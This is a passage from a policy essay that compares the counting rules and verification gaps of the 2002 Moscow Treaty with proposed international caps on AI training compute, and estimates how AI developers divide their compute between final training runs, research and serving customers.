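| Four converted submarines (4 × 24 × 8) | 768 |
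| Two submarines in overhaul (2 × 24 × 5) | 240 |
| Bomber weapons beyond the 500 or so counted (1,276 − 500) | 776 |
| Total | 1,784 |

Adding these to 2,200 gives 3,984. Counting every missile at its maximum, as Russia reportedly wanted, would have given an even higher total. The twelve submarines not in overhaul could carry 12 × 24 × 8 = 2,304 warheads, more than the whole ceiling. The Pentagon planned to load them with about half that number.

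The American method had some justification. The converted submarines carried non-nuclear missiles, and removing their launch tubes would have cost money. Powell argued that his method gave a more accurate count of the weapons available immediately or within days. He was probably right, since START I counted many warheads that weren't there. But Russia was worried about how many warheads the United States could have a year later, and the American count left that out. A compute ceiling without a counting rule would have a similar problem, because a developer could leave out any chips that were idle or under repair.

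Russia never said publicly what it counted. Its negotiators suggested that it would cut warheads by eliminating or converting missiles, launchers and bombers, but they never committed to this. The Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance* quotes a 2005 State Department report, which noted that Russia could use the American definition or "some other counting method". American officials were raising concerns about how Russia meant to count its reductions by early 2004, according to *Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT)*, a timeline by the nuclear security non-profit NTI.

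### Borrowing START I's inspectors

Powell told Congress that the treaty was "not constructed to be verifiable". He argued that it didn't need to be, since the United States would make its cuts whatever Russia did. The administration relied on START I's inspections and regular data exchanges for information about Russian forces. These continued for START I's own purposes, and American officials could use whatever they learned.

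But START I's inspectors checked that a missile had no more warheads than START I assigned to it. To protect design secrets, the US Navy placed a cover with eight spaces over the warheads of a Trident missile during inspections. An inspector could see that the missile didn't have nine warheads, but not whether it had eight or four. That was enough for START I, which counted the missile as eight warheads either way. Under the American method for the Moscow Treaty, the difference between eight and four warheads on each of 288 submarine missiles came to 1,152 warheads, more than half the ceiling.

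START I was also due to expire on 5 December 2009, three years before the Moscow Treaty's limit took effect. When Senator Richard Lugar pointed this out in 2002, Powell replied that there were some seven years to find an answer. The two governments didn't find one in time, and neither country had a treaty right to inspect the other's strategic forces until New START took effect fourteen months after START I expired.

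The new consultative bodies did little to make up for this. According to NTI's timeline, the implementation commission met twice a year in 2004, 2006 and 2007. Its work was confidential. The Congressional Research Service thought the commission had little to discuss because the treaty contained so few rules that a party could violate. A separate working group on transparency met four times, the last in January 2005, before the governments disbanded it.

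According to press reports in 2004, American intelligence agencies believed that Russia could deploy a few hundred warheads above the 2,200 limit without detection. Three hundred would be an excess of about 14%. The estimate also implies that the agencies expected to notice a much larger excess, so they could still check the ceiling roughly while START I's data exchanges were running.

### The Senate's objections and its 95-0 vote

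Powell defended the treaty before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 9 July 2002. Biden, its chairman, asked how binding a treaty could be in practice if it expired on the first day its limit applied. Powell told the committee not to focus on that day. He expected both sides to reach their final numbers earlier and perhaps to extend the treaty.

Biden also worried about reloading. Earlier treaties had required countries to destroy launchers but not warheads, so the leftover warheads were hard to use. The Moscow Treaty let a country keep both, so it could, he said, "rapidly marry them up again". Powell answered that the Russians had a good idea of how much the United States could reload and had signed anyway. He added that storing and maintaining weapons is expensive, which gives both countries a reason to scrap what they don't need.

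Russell Feingold objected to the withdrawal clause. Powell said the three-month notice period was a compromise suited to an uncertain future, and confirmed that the administration believed a president could withdraw without the Senate's approval.

John Kerry raised the most awkward objection, asking who the 1,700 warheads were for if Russia really was a partner. If they were a hedge against Russia, he asked, why didn't the United States insist on verification and on the destruction of warheads? He was especially afraid that poorly guarded Russian warheads would reach terrorists. Powell replied that earlier negotiators had also found warhead destruction too difficult to include, and that separate American aid programmes were helping Russia secure and dismantle its weapons.

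That was a fair answer about terrorists, but it didn't settle the question about verification. Most of Powell's case depended on good relations with Russia, and with those the two countries could have managed without a treaty, as Bush had first proposed. If relations turned bad, an unverified ceiling that either side could leave in three months would give little protection.

The committee nonetheless approved the treaty 19-0 in February 2003. The full Senate rejected an amendment, 45-50, that would have made the intelligence agencies report each year on how well they could monitor Russian compliance. It also rejected one, 44-50, that would have required the president to consult Congress 60 days before withdrawing from or extending the treaty. On 6 March the Senate approved the treaty 95-0, on condition that the president report every year on both countries' forces and planned reductions.

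The close votes on the amendments show that many senators wanted more from the treaty than they got. They supported it anyway, Republicans because it restricted American forces so little, and many Democrats because they hoped it would be a first step towards deeper cuts.

Russia's lower house of parliament, the Duma, postponed its vote because of the American invasion of Iraq. It approved the treaty 294-134 in May 2003, and the treaty took effect on 1 June. Under the Russian law, Russia was reportedly to consider withdrawing if other countries significantly built up their strategic forces or if a missile defence could seriously weaken Russia's deterrent.

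### What each side declared

The United States reached the ceiling years early. It had first planned to get there in 2012, then in 2010, but *United States Reaches Moscow Treaty Warhead Limit Early* (Kristensen, 2009) reported in February 2009 that it had just done so. The State Department later put the number of warheads covered by the ceiling in May 2009 at 2,126. The total American stockpile, including warheads in storage, was then about 5,200 (Kristensen, 2009, *State Department Confirms FAS Warhead Estimate*), so the ceiling left out about 3,000 warheads.

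Russia never declared a figure under the Moscow Treaty. According to NTI, outside experts estimated in January 2010 that Russia had close to 2,600 deployed warheads. If they were right, Russia was well over the limit of 2,200, but it wasn't violating the treaty because the limit wouldn't take effect for almost three more years.

New START replaced the Moscow Treaty on 5 February 2011, and both countries then declared their forces under the new treaty's rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting* lists 1,800 warheads for the United States and 1,537 for Russia on that date. The table shows these counts with the earlier ones.

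| Counting method | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| START I, July 2009 | 5,916 | 3,897 |
| Moscow Treaty, each side's own method | 2,126 (May 2009) | never declared; experts estimated about 2,600 (January 2010) |
| New START, February 2011 | 1,800 | 1,537 |

The first two American figures are only two months apart, but one is nearly three times the other, mostly because of counting rules. START I still counted empty silos, converted submarines and warheads that the Navy had already taken off its missiles.

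The drop in the Russian column is harder to explain. New START counted one warhead per bomber instead of START I's eight, a difference of 532 warheads for the 76 bombers Russia had in 2009. If the experts had counted bombers roughly as START I did, the rule change would explain about half of the drop from 2,600 to 1,537. Russia may also have retired other weapons in between, or the experts may have guessed too high. Outsiders can't tell without a Russian figure from before 2011.

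Neither country ever had to meet the Moscow Treaty's limit of 2,200 warheads, because New START replaced the treaty almost 23 months before the limit was due to take effect.

### Would the cuts have happened anyway?

The treaty was legally binding from June 2003. There is unusually good evidence on whether it also constrained what the United States did, because Bush had announced the same range six months before the signing. In his letter to the Senate, printed in the U.S. Senate's *The Moscow Treaty* (2002), he wrote that he had been "prepared to proceed unilaterally". Powell told the committee that "what we are doing in this treaty we were going to do anyway", and that Bush would have gone down to 2,200 even if Russia had stayed at 6,000.

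In June 2004 the US government announced that it would cut its whole stockpile of about 10,000 warheads, including those in storage, almost in half by 2012. It reached that goal in 2007, according to the Arms Control Association. The treaty did not limit stored warheads, so the government was following its own plans in cutting them, which supports the view that it was probably doing the same with deployed warheads.

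Russia was short of money, and its old missiles were wearing out faster than it could replace them. The Congressional Research Service estimated that after about ten years Russia might have 2,064 warheads if it built 30 new missiles a year with three warheads each, or 1,624 if it built ten a year with one warhead each. Either total would be below the treaty's limit of 2,200, and Putin had proposed a limit of 1,500 before the talks began. Both countries would have stayed under 2,200 without the treaty.

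There is some evidence that the treaty did constrain the two countries. Pentagon officials fought hard against a legally binding limit, which suggests that they expected it to reduce their flexibility. Neither country withdrew when relations worsened, even though withdrawal needed only three months' notice. Russia stayed in even though the Duma had named missile defence as a possible ground for withdrawal and Russia objected strongly, late in Bush's presidency, to American plans for missile defence sites in Poland and the Czech Republic. But staying in required almost nothing of Russia, since the Moscow Treaty itself did not limit its warheads until the end of 2012.

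The treaty probably made little difference to the number of warheads in either country. It could have mattered more if a later American president had wanted to stop the cuts, and Bush had said there should be a document that "outlives both of us". But the United States reached 2,200 warheads about two weeks after he left office, so the treaty never had to restrain a successor who disagreed with him.

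### What Russia got from a signature

Even if the treaty hardly changed the numbers, Russia had reason to push hard for one. Russia was going to lose weapons for lack of money whether or not the United States reduced its own. A treaty formally committed the United States to reductions too, so that the two countries would stay roughly equal, at least in deployed warheads. It also made that commitment legally binding beyond Bush's presidency.

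According to the Congressional Research Service, Russian officials cared even more about status. Russia was no longer the military or economic equal of the United States, but it could still sign an arms control treaty as one. Putin could also show his critics that cooperating with Washington had brought Russia something. Most of the Duma members who commented praised him for getting a "legally binding" treaty. Some Russian commentators were less impressed because the United States kept spare warheads and the missiles to put them on, while Russia would have to scrap its own.

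The Americans also had a reason to want a written agreement. In 1991 Bush's father had withdrawn most American tactical (shorter-range) nuclear weapons, and Moscow had promised to do the same without any formal agreement. Biden recalled at the hearing that opponents of arms control had since accused Russia of breaking that promise, and that estimates of its remaining tactical weapons ranged from a few thousand to 10,000. He assumed that the administration had chosen a treaty partly to avoid another such dispute. But the treaty didn't define what it limited, so it would not have helped much in such a dispute.

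As START I neared expiry, Russia again asked for a detailed treaty with definitions and counting rules. The Bush administration offered only to continue some of START I's monitoring. The Obama administration, like Russia, wanted inspections and counting rules, and the two countries signed New START in April 2010, more than eight years after Russia had first asked Bush for such a treaty.

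## What have drafters proposed to cap: single runs, chips or total compute?

Most proposals to limit compute would cap single training runs, because their drafters worry about one very capable model. Some would also limit how many chips anyone can connect without inspectors watching, or what share of a company's compute goes to AI research. Proposals for a yearly cap on each country's total compute, the closest match to the Moscow Treaty, are much harder to find.

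### A global ban on large systems

*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on the risk of human extinction from AI, recommended that governments prohibit AI systems above 1e24 FLOP, roughly the size of ChatGPT. Developers of somewhat smaller systems would have had to produce evidence that their work was safe.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), drafted with Akash Wasil, turned this idea into treaty articles. Governments would ban civilian and military AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 1e24 FLOP. For systems between a "Danger Threshold" of 1e21 FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold, developers would have to show that they follow safety rules, such as outside audits and risk assessments. Both thresholds apply to the compute needed to develop one system. Countries would not add up compute across systems over a year or any other period, so a country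 could build any number of systems at 9e23 FLOP.

The draft has no exceptions clause. This fits the usual argument for a cap, which is that if nobody knows how to build very powerful AI safely, armies and international laboratories don't either. But Miotti also wanted a future international agency to research "highly powerful" AI systems, and the draft leaves open whether the agency could train above the limit for that research.

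The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. Miotti expected them to lower the numbers over time, since better algorithms let developers build the same AI with less compute. Once the agency existed, it would adjust the thresholds itself, and it could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. It's unclear how the parties would decide before the agency existed, because the draft has no voting rule for the conference. A party could leave on six months' notice if it cited extraordinary events, whereas the Moscow Treaty required only three months' notice and no reason.

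### MIRI's limit on training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a much longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It also bans training above 1e24 FLOP, but adds inspectors and a procedure for smaller runs.

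| Size of the run (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 1e22 | No report or approval needed |
| 1e22 to 1e24 | Developer reports the run in advance and needs approval |
| Above 1e24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 1e23 | Banned |

The drafters would rather have limited what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limited training compute instead. They chose 1e24 FLOP because they don't expect models below it to be dangerous with current algorithms, and because it leaves some margin in case algorithms improve. The limit is a little below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3e24 FLOP.

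The last row of the table covers existing models. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 1e24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. No treaty can recall downloaded copies, so Scher and colleagues allow their continued use and ban only large amounts of further training. Miotti's draft is stricter, banning possession and use as well as development. GPT-4 was the first model above 1e25 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, and it was already on sale when Miotti published. If governments had adopted his draft as written, OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4.

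For a run between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP, the developer would hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the run's compute. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present at the data centre and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods from an approved list. A new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

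This is stricter than a plain per-run cap. The agreement sets no maximum number of runs, but the other country's inspector must sign for each one, so a country could do a thousand runs at 9e23 FLOP only if the inspector signed for all of them.

The Technical Body could grant exceptions for safe activities, such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exception could allow a run above 1e24 FLOP. But the United States and China, the only initial members of the Executive Council that oversees the agency, could each veto such an exception.

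The same two countries control changes to the thresholds. The Technical Body proposes new numbers, and either country can veto them. If waiting would be dangerous, the agency's director can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it. Amending the agreement also requires both countries' approval.

So one country could keep the thresholds where they are, and a fixed threshold gets weaker every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three annually. If China and the United States disagreed for three years, a run at 1e24 FLOP could by then produce a model that would have taken 2.7e25 FLOP at the start (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). They propose also restricting research into better algorithms, which would slow this weakening if it worked. That restriction is the most intrusive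 part of the agreement, since governments would have to track what thousands of researchers are working on.

A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to send its large chip clusters abroad or destroy them. The Moscow Treaty did not require a withdrawing country to give up any weapons.

MIRI doesn't expect governments to sign such an agreement soon. It sketches a path in which the United States and China first track their own chips, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

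### Two versions of the same draft

A second version of the text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. This version has the same numbers, including the limit of 1e23 FLOP on further training, but differs in who makes the decisions.

| | Agreement of November 2025 | Annotated draft |
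|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | United States and China at first | 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council |
| Runs from 1e22 to 1e24 FLOP | Both countries' inspectors approve in writing | Developer's government reports the run, and 30 days of silence from the agency counts as approval |
| Exceptions | Agency grants them, and either country can veto | Two-thirds vote of the council |
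| Lasting change to a threshold | Needs both countries | Majority vote of the council |
| Amendment of the text | Needs both countries | Every party accepts, or none objects within 90 days of a council recommendation |

The voting rule is probably the most important difference. In the annotated draft, ten of the fifteen members make a quorum, and a change passes with a majority of those voting. Six countries could therefore lower the limit for American developers against the wishes of the United States. The draft is easier on developers in that a run can go ahead if the agency doesn't reply within 30 days. But the agency can extend that period as often as it likes, and the developer's government can only appeal.

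It's hard to imagine either superpower accepting the annotated draft's council. The 2025 agreement gives both a veto, which is more realistic, but then a threshold that one of them likes may never be lowered.

### Chips in declared buildings

Both MIRI texts also regulate hardware, because a limit on training runs does little if people can train models on chips that nobody knows about. Chips in one place, or linked by a fast enough network, count as a cluster. A cluster with a capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a facility that the government has declared and inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory might have.

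This caps capacity only in clusters outside the declared facilities. A country could have ten million H100s as long as they were in monitored buildings, and the companies that own them could keep them. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, then update the register every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the agency certifies that they have been destroyed. The United States left submarines in overhaul out of its count under the Moscow Treaty, but the chip rule doesn't allow a similar exclusion.

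The number 16 comes from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at half their top speed in FP8, a number format in which an H100 is about twice as fast as in FP16. At that rate, 16 H100s perform about 1.6e16 operations a second. The table shows how long they would take to reach each limit.

| Limit on training (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|
| 1e22 (approval needed above this) | 7.3 days |
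| 1e23 (ban on further training of an existing model) | 73 days |
| 1e24 (ban on any run) | 2 years |

Two years is long enough to make a banned run unattractive, since the model might be out of date before it was finished. But someone could download an existing model and train it past the legal limit in about 73 days, with hardware that the agreement lets them keep outside declared facilities. Scher and colleagues accept that 16 may be too high and mention 8 as an alternative, which would double all the times. The agency's director could lower the number in an emergency, for 30 days at first, as with the training thresholds.

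### Aguirre's cap on a model and its ancestors

The essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023, revised 2025) comes closer to a limit on total compute. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, proposes capping the compute used to train a model at 1e27 FLOP and the speed at which it runs at 1e20 FLOP per second.

The training limit is a thousand times MIRI's. The developer with 100,000 H100s would need about 292 days to reach it at 40% utilisation. The speed limit is roughly the theoretical maximum speed of 101,000 H100s. It applies to a whole AI system, which may consist of several connected models, and is meant to stop a developer from making up for a smaller model by running it on far more hardware.

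Aguirre's training limit is a kind of total because, if one model generates training data for another, the compute that went into the first also counts toward the second. Suppose a developer uses 8e26 FLOP to train a large model and then 3e26 FLOP to train a smaller one on the large one's answers. A cap on single runs at 1e27 FLOP would allow both. Under the rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the smaller model counts as at least 1.1e27 FLOP and is illegal.

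But this total still covers only one model. A developer could train ten unrelated models at 9e26 FLOP each in the same year, for 9e27 FLOP altogether, and comply with the cap.

Aguirre allows no exceptions above either limit. Models below both would face lighter rules that depend on how autonomous, general and intelligent they are. In Keep the Future Human, he argues that the limits have to be hard and as unambiguous as possible for anyone to verify and enforce them.

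He would start with the United States alone. The president would ask every company that does business there or uses American-made chips not to begin a run above 1e27 FLOP. Within about a year, developers would also have to register runs above 1e25 FLOP. Any cluster capable of 1e18 FLOP per second, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep computing. Later, an international agency could lower the limits when algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could prove their systems were safe.

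The American government would tell other countries that it might lift its pause if they refused to take similar steps. The naval powers protected themselves in much the same way in 1930, when they reserved the right to build more ships if a country outside their agreement did.

### A share of compute instead of an amount

Caps on training runs leave researchers free to look for better algorithms. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, thinks this is a serious weakness. If a government only delays large runs, he argues, companies will keep improving their software with small experiments. Those improvements will go unused until the government permits another large run, and China could steal them before then. That run will use all of them at once, so progress will come in a sudden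 burst.

MIRI would deal with this by banning some kinds of research. Lifland would limit the compute available for research and development (R&D), because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In his illustration, a company could be allowed to use at most 10% of its compute for AI R&D while AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. He describes his overall confidence in the argument as medium.

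A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026) worked out in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* how a company could report such a share. It would log the hours each chip spends on each job, convert them to H100-equivalents and publish the breakdown, for example every two weeks. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

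The exceptions depend on how the company sorts its work. Serving customers doesn't count as capabilities research unless the company later trains on the results. Safety research doesn't count either, as long as it does little to make models more capable. An experiment that helps with both counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are on the edge.

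A share cap doesn't need amending for every new generation of chips, because it is set as a percentage, such as 10%. Lifland also describes conditional versions, where the restriction depends on a risk assessment or on what the models can do, so it could tighten or relax without a change to the rule.

But a fixed share allows more research whenever the company grows. A company that goes from 66% to 20% cuts its capabilities research by more than two-thirds, but if it later has 3.3 times as many chips, it can do as much as before (3.3 × 20% = 66%). The company could also raise its limit by buying chips it doesn't need. Suppose it has 100,000 H100-equivalents and may use 20,000 for research. If it buys another 50,000 H100-equivalents of cheap old chips and leaves them idle, it may use 30,000. Dean and Larsen list idle chips separately, so a careful drafter could apply the percentage only to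 chips in use.

The main advantage of a share cap over an aggregate ceiling on all compute is that companies could keep selling AI freely. But it requires auditors to see what the chips are being used for, whereas a cap on chips only requires counting them.

### No yearly total

The proposals add up quite different things:

| Proposal | Limit | What counts towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 1e24 FLOP | Developing one system |
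| Scher and colleagues, on training | 1e24 FLOP | One training run |
| Scher and colleagues, on chips | 16 H100-equivalents | One cluster outside the declared facilities |
| Aguirre, on training | 1e27 FLOP | One model and the models that supplied its data |
| Aguirre, on running | 1e20 FLOP per second | One AI system |
| Lifland | For example 10% | One company's AI research, as a share of its compute |

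None of these proposals limits the total FLOP that a company or country uses in a year. A brief search found no bill or draft treaty from 2026 that does.

The best-known American bills work differently. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organisations check their work. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) mentions no limit on compute among these duties.

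Anthropic has also sent members of Congress a draft bill. The company's earlier framework for the bill covered only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. These thresholds determine which developers must follow the rules, but the rules don't cap how much compute those developers can use. The government could ask a federal judge to block a model that posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

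Drafters probably avoid a yearly total because their main fear is a single dangerous model, which a yearly total wouldn't prevent. If a model trained with 1e27 FLOP could be catastrophic, a developer limited to 1e28 FLOP a year could still train it and have nine-tenths of the allowance left. A yearly total makes more sense for governments that want to slow the whole industry or stay roughly equal to a rival, as Russia did in 2002.

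### Three specimen clauses

A yearly total would be easy to write. The clauses below are illustrations, not actual proposals. They use an arbitrary ceiling of 1e28 FLOP a year for each country, which is what eight developers with 100,000 H100s each would use at 40% utilisation.

Illustration 1, in the form of the Moscow Treaty:

> Each Party shall limit its training compute so that the total does not exceed 1e28 FLOP in 2028 or in any later calendar year. Each Party shall decide for itself how to divide this total.

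The Moscow Treaty could set its limit for a single day because warheads are a stock. FLOP are a flow, so even the simplest clause must specify a period, but it leaves nearly everything else open, including what counts as training compute. Suppose that in one year a country's developers use 3e27 FLOP to pre-train models that they release, 4e27 to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, and 5e27 on experiments and failed runs. The country could honestly report any of three totals. If it counts all of this compute, the total is 1.2e28 and it has broken the treaty. If it leaves out experiments and failed runs, the total is 7e27, which is well below the limit. If it counts only pre-training, the total is 3e27, a quarter of the full amount.

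The word "its" is just as vague. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the compute might count as China's, Malaysia's, both or neither.

Illustration 2 adds a counting article to the first clause:

> (a) Training compute means every operation a developer performs to set or change a model's parameters, or to produce data for that purpose. It includes experiments and abandoned runs. (b) An operation counts for the Party on whose territory the chip is located, in the year the chip performs it. (c) A joint commission of the Parties may revise this article by consensus.

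Now the total is 1.2e28 FLOP, and the country has to cut 2e27. The Chinese company's rented chips count toward Malaysia's total, or toward no country's total if Malaysia hasn't signed, which would give the company a good reason to rent there.

Some cases are unclear. Suppose a chatbot answers customers' questions in March, and in June the developer decides to train on the answers. Nobody produced them for training, so paragraph (a) arguably excludes them, even though they serve the same purpose as data it includes. The article also doesn't specify how to count operations in different number formats, as any serious draft must. And because paragraph (c) requires consensus, a country that benefits from a gap can keep it open.

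The other countries would also have to believe whatever figure a government reported. The article does make a false report easier to recognise. Russia could have met the Moscow Treaty's limit by "some other counting method" without lying, but a government that had signed this article and reported 7e27 FLOP would be lying.

Neither clause limits the largest model, because a country could use the whole 1e28 FLOP for one run. Illustration 3 adds a sublimit:

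> Within the total, no training run shall exceed 1e26 FLOP. When a developer continues to train an existing model, the compute already used to train that model counts towards this limit.

A country could now do at most 100 runs of the largest size in a year. Without the second sentence, a developer could train a model with 1e26 FLOP, stop, and continue training it as a new run. After ten such runs, the model would have 1e27 FLOP of training, and no single run would have broken the limit. Under the MIRI agreement, inspectors could refuse to approve such a series, but without inspections the clause itself has to rule it out.

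It still leaves a way around the sublimit. A developer could train ten models with 1e26 FLOP each and use them to generate the training data for an eleventh of the same size. The eleventh is a new model, so only its own 1e26 FLOP count towards the sublimit, and the developer has complied. Under Aguirre's rule, all eleven would count, and the total of 1.1e27 FLOP would exceed his cap.

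## What would developers do with a total they could divide as they liked?

A developer under a yearly compute ceiling would choose what to cut, and keeping its largest training run would use relatively little of the total. In 2024, OpenAI's final training runs took roughly 7% of its compute spending. OpenAI could have left those runs unchanged under a ceiling that halved its compute that year.

### Where the compute goes

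The final training run produces the model that a company releases. Before that run, researchers test ideas in smaller runs, generate training data with existing models, and train some models that are never released. The compute used for all of this, including the final run, is R&D compute. Serving customers takes additional compute.

Companies rarely publish how they divide their chips. The best estimate for a leading developer comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, and is based on figures OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference that year. It also booked $1 billion for research compute, a cost it spread over several years. Epoch AI guessed that "several" meant two, so it doubled the $1 billion and added the training compute to get $5 billion for R&D.

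Epoch AI then estimated what the final training runs had cost. For GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges put the cost of the run between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. The central estimate for the final runs of all the models OpenAI released in the period is about $500 million, a tenth of what it spent on R&D compute.

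Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared them with OpenAI:

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
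| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. The percentages also measure spending rather than FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during research, when jobs fail or people debug code, so final runs make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending. If OpenAI's other research got half as many FLOP per dollar as its final runs, the final runs would account for 17.5% of its R&D FLOP, compared with 9.6% of its R&D spending.

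OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved in opposite directions. About 74% of OpenAI's compute spending went to R&D in 2024, but in 2025 the company divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Zitron (2026) was the first to report OpenAI's 2025 accounts, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, gives R&D spending of $19.18 billion, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, but neither figure isolates the final training runs.

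Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and at most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The outlet estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models. Customers wanted more compute than Anthropic had. Lower serving costs may explain part of the shift, but Anthropic evidently didn't always give customers priority when chips ran short.

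The 7% figure for OpenAI's final runs is two years old, and the share could be quite different today. The argument that follows would change only if the share were several times larger.

### Four ways to obey the same ceiling

Suppose a developer plans to use 1e27 FLOP next year and to divide it as OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, with one final run. A treaty then allows the developer only 5e26 FLOP for all purposes. The table lists some of the developer's options, in units of 1e25 FLOP.

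| | Final run | Experiments | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without a ceiling | 7 | 66 | 27 | 100 |
| Halve everything | 3.5 | 33 | 13.5 | 50 |
| Keep the run and all customers | 7 | 16 | 27 | 50 |
| Keep the run and half the experiments | 7 | 33 | 10 | 50 |
| Triple the run | 21 | 12 | 17 | 50 |

The developer complies with the ceiling in each of the last four rows, but its final run is smaller in only one of them. In the bottom row, it loses half its compute and still trains a model three times the size it had planned. The planned final run would fit under the ceiling unless the ceiling fell below 7e25 FLOP, a cut of 93%.

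A developer would also have reason to keep some compute for experiments and customers. It needs experiments to decide what to put into the final run, and customers to pay for it. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, so each dollar of serving compute brought in nearly seven dollars of revenue. A developer that gave up most of its customers to protect a training run might not be able to afford the run.

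A shortage of chips has already forced OpenAI to make choices like these. When its image generator became wildly popular in March 2025, it moved "a bunch of compute from research" to the product, its president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview quoted by Gizmodo. He called this "sacrificing the future for the present". Later, OpenAI often refused compute to researchers who didn't work on large language models, or gave them too little to test their ideas, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). The teams behind the company's image and video models also felt neglected.

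A compute shortage forces the same kind of choice as a treaty ceiling would. On this evidence, a developer under a ceiling would probably cut side projects and exploratory research before its flagship model. The ceiling would then change the developer's behaviour, but work on the flagship model, which most worries the treaty's supporters, would continue.

### The case for leaving the mix free

A rule that limits only the sum lets companies keep their research plans to themselves. Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" but doesn't tell prospective investors how the company decides the split. This secrecy is commercially useful because, as Denain and Wu note, companies behind the frontier can save on experiments by learning what worked for the leaders, or merely that something is possible. A sudden shift of chips into one kind of training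 would give a rival company a useful hint, and a treaty that exposed such a shift would give the same hint to a rival country.

Letting developers divide the total as they like also protects a treaty from becoming obsolete when the source of progress changes. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used to train each full generation of GPT with about 100 times the compute of the one before, but it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Anyone watching the largest run would have seen a slowdown, although GPT-5 was more capable. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, and a drafter in 2024 could hardly have set a sensible sublimit for that. Epoch AI estimated for that year that the extra training that turned ordinary models into OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of the original training compute.

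Inference could cause the same problem. An AI agent may call its model hundreds of times on a long task, and over many tasks these calls can use more compute than training the model did. A ceiling on all compute already covers this use, while a ceiling on training compute would need an amendment to cover it.

The other advantage of a total without sublimits is that it avoids a diplomatic dispute over whose developers the sublimits favor. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much on R&D compute in 2024 as MiniMax did in its reporting year. Suppose a sublimit let developers use at most 15% of their R&D compute for final runs. MiniMax, at 22.6%, would have to cut back. OpenAI, at 9.6%, could carry on, although its final runs cost about fifteen times as much. China would see this as a rule written for American companies. If the sublimit were an absolute amount that suited MiniMax, the Americans would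 object instead.

A single total avoids that fight. A country with few chips could sign without giving anything up, and a country with many could divide its compute between customers and research without anyone's permission. The United States and Russia reached agreement this way in 2002. The ease of agreement is also a reason for concern, because each side signs expecting to keep what it values most, which for both may be the largest training run.

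### Why limiting the runs alone may not be enough

The obvious response, a sublimit on final runs, is subject to Lifland's objection that unused software improvements pile up if research continues while large runs wait. How much piles up depends on what the rule still permits.

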